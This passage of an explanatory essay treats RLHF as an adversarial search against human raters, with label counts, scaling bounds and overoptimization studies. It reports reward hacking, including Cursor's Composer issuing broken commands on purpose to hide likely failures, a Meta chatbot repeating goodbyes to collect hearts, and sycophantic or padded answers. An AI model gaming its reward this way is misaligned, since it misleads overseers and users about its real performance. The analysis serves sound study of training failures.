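*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves more generally that, with unlimited data, comparisons with this kind of noise reveal how far apart two options are, while noiseless comparisons reveal only their order. The result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

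Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, doubt that developers can infer how much better one response is than another from how often raters waver. Raters may not waver more when the difference is smaller, and even if they do, developers have to know the exact relationship in advance. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi also prove that under another plausible form of noise, in which a response wins in proportion to its value, even unlimited comparisons can leave the trained model far from the best it could have been.

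Missing magnitudes matter because a model cannot tailor its habits perfectly to every prompt. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) points out that rankings alone do not determine how to trade a gain on one prompt against a loss on another. For example, backtracking, where a model stops to reconsider its reasoning, makes many answers slightly longer but corrects a few that would have been wrong. For each of 50 reasoning questions, Zhao and colleagues paired two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. If training counts each of those small losses as heavily as a rare large gain, it can discourage backtracking even though backtracking makes the model more accurate.

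Besides rater noise, variation in the policy's responses also provides a graded signal, much as the attacker's varied copies of a picture do. Even with perfectly consistent raters, some confident answers would win and others would lose, and the share that won would rise gradually as the policy improved. Rater noise helps most when one kind of answer would otherwise lose every time. The noise has to vary from one judgment to the next, though, and a person who sees the same pair twice may repeat the first answer. New pairs and disagreements between people supply fresh variation.

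### Differences between a rater and a classifier

An attacker chooses every query, but in RLHF the policy usually generates both responses. A comparison provides information about an exploit only if exactly one response contains it. If a share $q$ of responses contains the exploit and the two responses are independent, this happens in $2q(1-q)$ of pairs. When 1% of responses contain the exploit, about 2% of pairs are useful, so 780 useful comparisons would require about 39,000 pairs. The share of useful pairs is also about 2% when 99% of responses contain the exploit. Raters then seldom see an alternative, so an established exploit is hard to unlearn from comparisons alone.

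A rater also ranks responses without classifying them. The attacker knows the attack on the classifier has worked when it returns the label "bus", but winning a comparison means only that the other response seemed worse. If both responses are wrong, one of them still wins unless the rater can declare a tie or reject both. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking raters to flag especially poor responses or say how strong a preference is, and in theory even a little of this information helps a lot.

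Finally, a policy doesn't have to keep its response close to an original. The Boundary Attack uses most of its queries to make the altered picture look more like the original cat, whereas a policy can change an answer's length, tone and content all at once. That freedom makes the search easier but success harder to interpret, because a response that wins a comparison may simply be better. With the altered picture, the classifier's label is plainly wrong because anyone can still see a cat.

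## How many queries a training run spends on its raters

Queries are easy to count in an attack on an image classifier, because each picture the attacker submits is one query. It is less obvious what counts as a query when training on human ratings. Developers could count the raters' judgments, the distinct prompts those judgments cover, the raters themselves, or the information in the judgments. They could also count how often the reward model scores an output, but it can score millions of outputs without anyone consulting a human.

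### Five ways of counting

The number of queries in a training run depends heavily on whether you count rankings or pairwise comparisons. In 2022, 40 contractors helped to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3. They ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,207 training prompts, or about 830 rankings per person if they shared the work evenly. Ranking four responses produces 6 comparisons and ranking nine produces 36, so the reward model learned from between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

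But those comparisons overlap, because a contractor who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. There are 362,880 ways to order nine responses, so a full ranking contains at most 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 separate comparisons could contain. All the rankings together contain at most 150,000 to 610,000 bits, which would fit in 80 kilobytes. When the developers shuffled the pairs into one dataset as if they were separate judgments, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, learning peculiarities of the training examples that did not hold for new ones.

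Some newer datasets involve far more people. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of 40,476 response pairs, with contributions from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Three to five annotators judged each pair, which averages roughly 20 to 30 judgments per person. The team then averaged the three judgments on each pair that agreed best into one label. A model trained on this collection gets much less evidence about the quirks of any one rater than InstructGPT did, but plenty about quirks that most raters share.

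The information in a label depends on which answers raters can give and how much of each answer developers keep. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies choose and use such data, quotes the AI company Anthropic as saying that raters for its 2022 dataset indicated how strong each preference was, but that it used the strengths only to discard the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal. Each remaining label could carry at most one bit. The HelpSteer3 annotators chose among six grades of preference, so each label could carry up to 2.6 bits.

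Users who react to a chatbot provide much less information per message. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained one of Meta's Llama models to earn "Love" reactions, hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages get one, so the average message yields about 0.01 bits. The reward model's training set contained a million messages, 100,000 of them with hearts. At a rate of 0.1%, users produce that many hearts in about 100 million messages.

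Developers can get more out of each label by choosing which pairs to show. According to Liu and colleagues, the information a comparison gives about the reward model's parameters is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the first response wins. If one side wins 95% of the time, the comparison gives about a fifth as much information as an evenly matched one, because the developers could have guessed the result. (The earlier table shows more bits for lopsided comparisons because it measures how well one judgment identifies the better response when nobody knows beforehand which it is.) *RightDiff* (2026) starts from a pool of about 109,000 public pairs but trains its reward model on only about 55,000: 50,000 in a first, supervised stage and 5,000 borderline cases in a reinforcement learning stage. The borderline cases are pairs that the reward model judged correctly in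 two to six of eight attempts after the first stage.

Calls to the reward model are far cheaper than any of this. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the chip maker NVIDIA used a reward model that reads two responses and scores both. Each training step used 128 prompts with 16 responses each. Comparing every pair of responses would have taken 120 calls per prompt, and NVIDIA considered this approach too much computation for large groups. It instead arranged the responses in a circle and compared each with the next, which took 16 calls per prompt and 2,048 per step. After 20 steps, the reward model had made more comparisons than there are pairs in HelpSteer3, one of the human-rated datasets used to train it.

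NVIDIA has since used other schemes. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes returning to comparing all pairs of responses, while *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes comparing every response with one fixed response from Google's Gemma 4. At Meta, Han and colleagues ran about 10,000 steps, each with 128 prompts and four responses per prompt, so their reward models scored around five million responses.

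### Published label counts

Early training runs used few human ratings. In 2017, OpenAI's simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. Two years later, Ziegler's team used 5,000 four-way choices to change a model's writing style and 60,000 to teach it to summarise. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) draws on the 70,781 training comparisons left in Anthropic's 2022 dataset after discarding examples longer than 512 tokens.

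For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Later batches tended to be larger because Meta kept adding annotators and the annotators got faster. But they increasingly reported that the two responses were about equally good, because each new version of the model wrote better responses. Late comparisons therefore tended to reveal less than early ones about which response was better.

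Developers now often mix human labels with generated ones. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained its reward model on 82,000 pairs, at most about 50,000 of them from human-labeled datasets. NVIDIA generated others by having a stronger model write bad responses and a weaker model write good ones, so it knew the intended order without asking anyone. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) mentions a larger training set for its reward model but gives no number, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* gives none for its newly collected preference data.

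Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions in each cycle and can produce a new version about every five hours. They do not say how many user judgments this involves.

| Year | Data | Published count | Period |
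|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI's backflip | About 900 comparisons | History |
| 2019 | Ziegler's team, style and summaries | 5,000 and 60,000 four-way choices | History |
| 2022 | InstructGPT | 33,207 prompts with rankings, or 0.2 to 1.2 million pairs | History |
| 2022 | Anthropic's dataset, after length filtering | 70,781 comparisons | History |
| 2023 | *Llama 2* | Over 1 million comparisons | History |
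| 2025 | HelpSteer3 | 40,476 pairs, with 3 to 5 raters each | Recent |
| 2025 | Han and colleagues | 1 million user messages, 100,000 with hearts | Recent |
| 2025 | *Nemotron-Cascade* | 82,000 pairs, partly generated | Recent |
| 2026 | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | None given | Recent |
| 2026 | *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | None given | Recent |
| 2026 | Cursor's Composer | None given | Recent |
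| 2026 | *RightDiff* | Pool of about 109,000 public pairs from mixed sources, about 55,000 for training | Recent |

The same number of ratings can also have very different effects depending on their source. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compared sources of human preferences at matched budgets. Models trained on HelpSteer3 improved steadily as the budget grew. Models trained on a dataset that infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments stopped improving or got worse, and in every model family they fell below the untrained baseline. Reddit scores depend on jokes and visibility as well as helpfulness, so more of this data partly gives the model more evidence about what gets upvoted.

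### How gains grow with the number of comparisons

Suppose a developer has $M$ comparisons and allows the policy an average drift of $K$ nats from the reference policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show that the attainable gain in reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$. They prove this for a simplified setting with a fixed stock of possible responses. Each response's reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For any given prompt, each response is a candidate answer with probability $p$.

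Someone picks $M$ pairs of responses in advance, without knowing the rewards or which prompt will come up, and a rater judges each pair. The policy then uses the labels to choose among the candidate answers. Its gain $\Delta$ is the average reward of its choices minus $\mu$, the average that a policy would get if it ignored rewards altogether. With natural logarithms, the bound is

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

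The number $p$ is a crude measure of how well labels carry over between prompts. If $p=1$, every response suits every prompt, so all the comparisons are relevant to any prompt. If $p=0.001$, only about one in a thousand of the compared responses suits a given prompt.

The proof derives one limit from the labels and another from the drift, and the smaller one applies. The $M$ labeled pairs contain at most $2M$ different responses, and at most about $2pM$ of these are candidates for a given prompt. The labels give no information about the remaining responses, so their expected reward stays at $\mu$. The policy can therefore do no better than to pick the best candidate that a rater has compared.

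The best of many draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If heights follow a bell curve, the tallest of 100 people is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the tallest of 10,000 only about 3.9. To get the formula, let $Z$ be the amount by which the best compared candidate exceeds $\mu$, or zero if none does. For any $t>0$,

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]}\le\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big]\le 1+2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}\le(1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

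The second step replaces the largest of many terms with their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $\mathbb{E}[Z]\le\log(1+2pM)/t+t\sigma^2/2$, and minimizing the right-hand side over $t$ gives $\mathbb{E}[Z]\le\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

The drift limit follows in much the same way. A policy that ignores rewards gets an ordinary draw from the bell curve, and a standard inequality from information theory limits how much the average can rise when the policy moves by $K$ nats. The inequality gives $\Delta\le K/t+t\sigma^2/2$, and the $t$ that minimizes this bound gives $\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

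A well-designed dataset can come close to this ceiling. With $M$ comparisons, raters can judge every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and so rank them completely. When the budgets are large, a policy that picks the highest-ranked candidate within its drift limit gets at least about 71% of the ceiling. This also holds with Bradley–Terry noise, because averaging over many comparisons recovers nearly the right order.

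The logarithm under a square root makes extra labels remarkably weak. The table gives the limit set by the labels alone, in units of $\sigma$:

| Comparisons | $p=1$ | $p=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.77 | 1.26 |
| 10,000 | 4.45 | 2.47 |
| 300,000 | 5.16 | 3.58 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.39 | 3.90 |

With $p=1$, a 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only about 37%. Doubling the limit from its value at 600 comparisons would take over a trillion comparisons. With $p=0.001$, the same 500-fold increase nearly triples the limit, because hardly any of the first 600 comparisons are relevant. If the drift allowance $K$ is 10 nats and $p=1$, comparisons beyond about 11,000 do not raise the limit at all.

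### The law in an experiment

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They call it the gold model because its scores count as the true reward. They used it to judge 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 prompts, then trained smaller reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 responses and used the small model to choose the best of $N$. They tried many values of $N$ and recorded the highest average gold score.

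For the smallest model and noiseless labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve still explained about 95% or more for the larger models, for labels with realistic noise, and when the team reweighted responses by their exponentiated scores, as ideal training would.

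The experiment is strong evidence for slow growth but weaker evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest model, plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation, which is statistically indistinguishable from the square root's 99.2%, and it fitted slightly better with noisy labels. The square root had a statistically significant advantage for the two larger models on noiseless labels. The team increased $M$ by adding prompts, so the results do not separate the value of more labels from the value of more varied ones. The team also used the gold scores to find the best $N$, which a developer with only the small model's scores could not do.

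The 37% figure doesn't describe these results either. Choosing the best of 8,192 responses corresponds to a drift of about 8 nats. If $p=1$, drift would be the tighter limit from about 1,500 comparisons onward, but the measured gains kept growing well past that point. Labels may have carried over to new prompts much less than $p=1$ assumes, or the small models may have stayed far below the ceiling.

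### What the ceiling applies to

In the theorem, "reward" means whatever the labels record. If raters record their approval, the theorem limits the total gain in approval but doesn't determine how much comes from merit and how much from exploiting the raters. In the earlier example with questions too hard for the policy, approval rose from 30% to 58% while correctness stayed at zero. Having few labels offers little protection in this model. With $p=1$, the limit at 600 comparisons is already 73% of the limit at 300,000, although the actual gain may fall below the limit.

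The bell curve is a substantial assumption. If a few exploits won exceptionally high approval, the distribution would have a heavier upper tail, and gains could grow faster with $M$. On four test prompts the team examined, the gold scores had a longer tail on the low side, but those scores came from a reward model rating an untrained policy's responses. The theorem also requires the pairs to be fixed in advance. Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly rounds from successively better models, and an image attacker chooses each query based on the last answer, so neither process meets this requirement.

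The most important assumption for exploits is that rewards are independent. If they are, comparing two responses reveals nothing about a third that no rater has seen. Real reward models learn features that many responses share, which is why the small models in the experiment could improve the choice among new responses. If raters slightly favour a confident tone, labels on old answers help predict approval of new ones, and the theorem does not limit that kind of learning.

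### The cost of a reusable exploit

Llama 2's million comparisons are fewer than the 2.7 million queries that the label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues typically needed for one image. But the attack has to start over for each image, while an exploit that works on every prompt can be reused, so the totals alone don't show that training has too few queries to find what fools a rater. Attacking $k$ images at $Q$ queries each takes $kQ$ queries, whereas finding the exploit takes a fixed number of labels, $C$, or $C/k$ for each of $k$ uses.

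In the earlier example, 780 comparisons were enough to detect that raters chose the more confident response 55% of the time. Even a recent image attack needs a median of 39 queries per image, so 780 queries would be enough for only about 20 images. Once the policy has learned the confident tone, it can use it on a million prompts, which works out to less than a thousandth of a comparison per prompt.

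The chatbot trained on hearts is an example from a real product. Users often send a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. By the same statistical standard as before, about 10,000 such messages would be enough to detect a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%. If 0.72% of messages contain "bye", as they did for the model trained without the Love reward, about 1.4 million messages would include that many, and Meta's hearts came from something like 100 million.

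Han and colleagues found that "bye" appeared in 2.8% of responses from the model they trained hardest on Love, an increase of about 21,000 goodbyes per million responses. In one conversation, the model kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Hearts rose by 28% in a live test, while the model's helpfulness score fell by 16%. The evidence is incomplete, because the most visible change was a more cheerful tone and the team did not measure how many of the additional hearts came from the goodbyes.

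Composer learned tricks that worked on just as wide a range of tasks. When it was likely to fail a task, it deliberately issued a broken command, because Cursor discarded examples with broken commands and the failure never counted against it. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since the reward did not penalise code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues say that the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if they had not noticed and changed the reward. Both tricks exploited how Cursor turned users' reactions into rewards more than any mistake by the users.

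Some exploits can't be reused. A wrong step hidden in one proof may fool a rater but be useless anywhere else, and finding it would take a search much like the attack on a single image. Published datasets usually contain only a few judgments per prompt, which makes them poorly suited to such a search. A policy may need fewer queries, though, if it has already learned from its pretraining text what people tend to overlook. Image attackers can also reduce the number of queries per image by using one surrogate to develop attacks on many images.

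## Reward models as stand-ins for raters and whether their exploits fool people

An attacker with a good surrogate for an image classifier can fool the classifier thousands of times with a few thousand queries in total. Developers who use RLHF also build a surrogate, a reward model that imitates the raters and then takes their place. Policy training finds outputs that the reward model scores highly, so the danger to raters depends on how many of those outputs would fool the raters too.

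### Attacking a copy

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked a classifier of handwritten digits that the company MetaMind hosted online. The classifier returned a label for each picture and nothing else. The attack has five steps:

1. Collect a few pictures of digits and query the target for their labels. In one version, the researchers drew 100 digits themselves on a laptop trackpad.
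2. Train a private network, the copy, on those labels.
3. Make a new picture from each old one by changing its pixels in the direction that most affects the copy's answer. In symbols, $x'=x+\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_c(x)\big)$, where $F_c$ is the copy's score for the label $c$ that the target gave and $\lambda$ is the size of the change.
4. Query the target for the labels of the new pictures, retrain the copy and repeat. Each round doubles the collection, so six rounds turn 100 pictures into 6,400.
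5. Alter fresh pictures using the copy's gradient, and send them to the target.

The third step saves most of the queries. When the researchers queried the target with random noise, the copy learned nothing useful. Images near the point where the copy's answer changes are more informative because they show where the target's answer changes.

MetaMind's classifier was right about 95% of the time on ordinary digits, but it mislabeled 79% of the 10,000 altered ones. The attack used less than one query per mislabeled digit. Starting from 150 standard test images instead of the trackpad drawings raised the mislabeling rate to 84%. A follow-up, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), used only 800 queries to make a classifier hosted by Amazon mislabel 96% of altered inputs and one hosted by Google mislabel 89%.

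The copy built from trackpad drawings was poor, recognising only 67% of ordinary digits. On traffic signs, attacks made using a copy with 60% accuracy transferred as well as or better than those made using copies with 71%. Transfer depended on whether the copy and the target reacted to the same changes in a picture, and Papernot's team found that their gradients were correlated.

Ilyas and colleagues cite an attack on Clarifai's classifier in which only 18% of the images got the specific wrong label the attacker wanted. The attacker sent Clarifai no queries and relied on networks trained on public images, so a model trained to copy Clarifai's own answers might have done better.

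### The reward model as the copy

When RLHF is viewed as a black-box attack, the raters are the target, their comparisons are the queries, and the reward model is a copy of the raters. Policy training attacks this copy, and the result reaches the target when people next see the model's outputs.

Unlike the copy of MetaMind's classifier, reward models can be quite accurate on ordinary text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. On summaries from a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, their larger reward model agreed with a rater 71% of the time, while two raters agreed with each other 69% of the time. But a copy that matches its target on ordinary inputs can still differ greatly from it on inputs that a search has picked out.

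Papernot's attacker could compute the copy's gradient, whereas policy training normally uses only the reward model's scores. Policy training is therefore a black-box attack on the reward model, and each query takes very little compute. Developers also want the reward model to match the raters accurately, and the penalty for drift limits the attack.

If a trick fools only the stand-in model, an image attacker has wasted their time, whereas a developer has a bad model that raters can recognise as bad. If the trick also fools the raters, the developer sees high scores and high approval and has no obvious reason to look further.

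### Three kinds of exploit

| Kind of exploit | Reward-model score | Raters' approval | Does training favour it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-only | Too high | Not raised | Yes |
| Shared | Too high | Too high | Yes |
| Rater-only | Not raised | Too high | No |

A copy-only exploit raises the approval that the reward model predicts but not the approval that raters give. A rater-only exploit might be a kind of invented citation that impresses raters but appeared in too few recorded comparisons for the reward model to learn its effect on ratings. The policy may still produce such citations by chance. If raters see and approve them in a later round of labeling, the reward model can learn to score them highly, and the exploit becomes shared.

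To see which errors should transfer, write the reward model's score for a response as

$$r = q + e + a$$

where $q$ is the response's quality, $e$ is the raters' error and $a$ is the copying error. The raters' approval, on the same scale, is $q+e$. The error $e$ is inherited from the raters' labels, as with the hovering robot hand, so it should fool them too. The error $a$ is accidental, and comes from having limited data, a particular network or a particular random starting point. Raters have no reason to share it.

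Suppose the three parts vary independently across responses, each following a bell curve, with variances $\sigma_q^2$, $\sigma_e^2$ and $\sigma_a^2$. If training selects responses that score $\Delta$ above average, each part accounts for a share of the gain in proportion to its variance:

$$\mathbb{E}[q-\bar q\mid r]=\Delta\,\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2+\sigma_a^2}$$

and likewise for $e$ and $a$. With variances of 6, 1 and 3, responses that score 2 points above average are 1.2 points better in quality. Raters overrate them by 0.2 points, so approval rises by 1.4, and the remaining 0.6 is copying error. A developer who shows these responses to raters will notice the missing 0.6 but not the 0.2.

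If the developer perfects the copy, $a$ disappears, and the same 2-point gain consists of about 1.7 points of quality and 0.3 points of rater error. The model is better, but it also exploits the raters slightly more. Perfecting the reward model removes the exploits that fool only the copy and leaves every exploit that the raters consistently fall for.

In this simple version, quality and approval always rise with the score, so it can't explain why approval sometimes falls during training. Approval can fall only if the parts are related, for example if the strangest text has both the largest copying errors and the lowest quality.

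### Exploits that people reject

To produce such a fall on purpose, Stiennon's team trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, with different penalties for drift. Raters then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. Training past the point where a higher score still brings a higher true reward is called overoptimization.

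One of the overtrained policies had drifted 250 nats from the reference policy. The team wanted summaries of under 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the drift was more than 5 nats per token, as if every token had become about 180 times as likely. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, which describes the project, includes some of this policy's summaries. For a post in which a 28-year-old man asked if he was too old to take up gymnastics, the summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The policy's summaries of other posts used many of the same phrases, and most ended with a misspelled plea for help.

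The plea for help may have come from something the raters wanted. Many Reddit posts ask for advice, and a good summary keeps the question. But the researchers tested their reward models on posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice. When they added "What should I do?" to a good summary, the smaller reward model scored the altered version higher about two-thirds of the time, and the larger one did so about a quarter of the time. A reward model can therefore make an accidental error by applying a sound preference where it doesn't fit.

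Experiments on overoptimization often involve no people. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) charted how it develops using a larger reward model in place of human annotators. The 2022 paper's curves therefore show how exploits transfer from one model to another. In an Anthropic test described in RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, researchers split the human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimized a policy against one model and scored it with both. A gap between the two scores reveals accidental errors, but it can't reveal mistakes that raters made in both halves.

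In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) looked for exploits that work on three leading reward models but not on people. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to write responses that the target reward model scores above an ordinary answer and that a second reward model scores as low as possible. Some of the resulting responses just repeated the prompt, some had no punctuation, and some were long answers with random text in the middle. For comparison, the team also collected responses from policies trained in the ordinary way, but for three times the optimal time. Four people then judged 50 samples per method without knowing which method had produced each response. The table gives the share of pairs in which they judged the higher-scoring response to be worse.

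| Reward model | Adv-RM | Ordinary training, continued too long |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 18% |

The results in the middle column show that these reward models have serious copy-only exploits, but they are weak evidence of how common such exploits are in general, because Adv-RM searched for responses on which two reward models disagreed, which is where accidental errors should be. The test in the right-hand column is closer to RLHF, and there people sided against the reward model only about a fifth of the time. Many of the responses in that test were good answers with small quirks such as too much formatting. Others may have been shared exploits, which the test would have missed because it counts the reward model as right whenever people agree with it. Bukharin's team acknowledges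 that Adv-RM can similarly miss a bad response if all the reward models score it highly.

The exploits barely transferred between reward models either, with weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. Yet when Llama 405B, a language model from Meta, judged the attacks on Llama-Nemotron in place of people, it caught only 24% of the pairs, while human judgments counted them as successful attacks 83% of the time. On the other two reward models, it did about as well as people. Llama-Nemotron is built on one of Meta's Llama models, so the judge and the target may have had the same weakness.

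In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found exploits even further from ordinary writing. They had a language model write a response, replaced every token with another according to a fixed random table, and sent the resulting nonsense to a top-ranked reward model. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model using only the scores. At first, about 1% of the scrambled responses outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. By the end of training, all 800 test responses did, with an average score of 43.8 against GPT-5's 17.5. Purely random tokens averaged −3.4 and never outscored GPT-5, so the high scores came from particular patterns found during training, such as long repetitions of programming terms, and not from strangeness alone.

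The researchers did not ask people to rate the gibberish, but people would be very unlikely to prefer it to a real answer. The exploits were also fragile. In a version that used a different replacement table, cutting responses from 2,048 tokens to 1,792 reduced the average score from above 30 to about 7. An ordinary policy would be unlikely to find exploits this extreme, because it writes real words and is penalized for drift, and Zhang's team removed both restraints. Milder versions do occur in practice. In his lectures on RLHF, Lambert lists repeating rare tokens and giving wordy, confident answers among the ways that policies game a reward model.

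In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of whether a readable exploit transfers to people. They used a language model as the judge and trained a second model to write instructions that would make a third model's answers score higher. The judge's average score rose by 0.64 on a 10-point scale. Three judges not used in training also gave higher scores, by 0.31 to 0.49 points. But expert annotators who did not know which answers had been written with the instructions gave the two sets averages of 6.22 and 6.24. Accuracy on mathematics and reasoning questions was 45.9% without the instructions and 44.2% with them. The instructions had mainly added neat paragraphs with explanatory headers, which apparently raised the judges' scores.

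An exploit that works on several AI judges may therefore not fool people. The judges could have picked up a shared error from similar training text rather than from raters. However, the annotators in this experiment were experts told to assess correctness, and a hurried rater might give more credit for neat headers.

### Exploits that work on people too

Length is the best-documented preference that raters and reward models share. Stiennon's raters tended to choose longer summaries, and the trained policies wrote summaries of the maximum length. Raters preferred the larger policy's summaries to human ones 70% of the time, or 65% after the researchers corrected for length. The raters were careful. The researchers had trained and monitored them, and the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than the researchers agreed with one another. Some of the preference for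 length was also justified, because a longer summary can cover more of the post.

The reward model favoured length more strongly than the raters did. The team asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether other people and the reward model favoured the edited versions. When the edit made the summary longer, both favoured it 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people favoured it 76% of the time and the larger reward model only 66%. Part of the reward model's bias towards length therefore came from the raters, and the rest was its own error. A policy that pads its answers will be rewarded for both until the answers get too long for raters.

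People and reward models also share a weakness for answers that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that both sometimes choose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Zhang and colleagues contrast their gibberish with long or flattering responses, which can look more helpful even to a careful reader.

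These cases show that raters and reward models share some errors, but not that searching against a model of people can find new exploits that work on the people themselves. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested that directly in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They recorded people's choices in simple games, trained a neural network to predict each next choice, and used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against the network. Then they had the adversary play against real participants.

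In one game, participants repeatedly chose between two options, and the adversary decided when each would pay out. It had to assign the same number of rewards to both, yet it got people to choose its target option about 70% of the time. In another, participants had to press a button for one symbol and hold back for another. The adversary chose the order of the symbols, which increased errors by almost 25%. In a third, participants invested money with a partner, and the adversary could steer them either toward giving it more money or toward an even split.

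This was a substitute-model attack on people, and it worked. However, the adversary had a big advantage over a policy in RLHF because it could watch each participant's choices and adapt. The participants were also learning from rewards in a game rather than judging whether an answer was right, so the 70% figure doesn't measure how often a rater would approve a wrong answer.

Exploits can transfer to people even from stand-in models that were not fitted to human choices. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs to fool a group of image classifiers, then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. Participants had to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes on these pictures than on controls with the same alterations flipped upside down, which changed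 the pixels just as much. When a photograph fit neither label, the alterations made people more likely to choose the one the attack targeted.

Adversarial images can also influence people who get more than a brief glimpse of them. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) let people look for as long as they liked at two altered versions of one photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version that the attack had pushed toward "cat" more often than the 50% expected by chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. Nobody mistook a vase for a cat, and the effect on people was far smaller than on the classifiers, which confidently gave the wrong label.

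Still, these results complicate the idea that accidental errors should not transfer to people. Classifiers and people both learn from the regularities of the visible world, and some apparent quirks of the network are also faint tendencies in people. The same might be true of text, though neither experiment tested it. A faint tendency in raters would be enough for RLHF to exploit, because a policy can use the same trick on every prompt. Finding out whether a particular policy has done this requires a check that doesn't depend on the raters, such as the one Wen and colleagues used.

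### Training without a separate reward model

DPO, which fits the policy straight to the recorded comparisons, seems to leave no copy to attack. But the formula for the ideal policy can be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. Substituting the rest into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the quantity that DPO minimises for each recorded pair:

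$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

This fits a reward model in the usual way, except that a response's score is how much more likely the policy has made it. The policy is therefore its own reward model, and each update changes both the stand-in for the raters and the policy's behaviour.

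The policy still learns the errors inherited from raters. In the earlier example, the 55% preference for a confident tone corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2 points, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the ideal policy gives the confident answer about 7.4 times as often ($e^{2}$). Ideal training against a separate reward model produces the same ratio, because both methods have the same optimum when the labels are unlimited and the fit is perfect.

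With limited labels, standard RLHF and DPO can go wrong in different ways. Standard RLHF samples new responses and scores them, so it can find and reinforce a strange response that the reward model overrates. Basic DPO doesn't sample or score new responses, so it doesn't search for these errors. But its formula depends only on the gap between the winner and the loser, so it doesn't control what happens to responses outside the recorded pairs. Suppose the reference policy gives each response in a pair 10% of the time. If training reduces the winner to 5% and the loser to 0.1%, the gap widens by $3.9\beta$ and the fit improves, but almost 15% of the probability moves to responses that no rater compared, some of which could be terrible.

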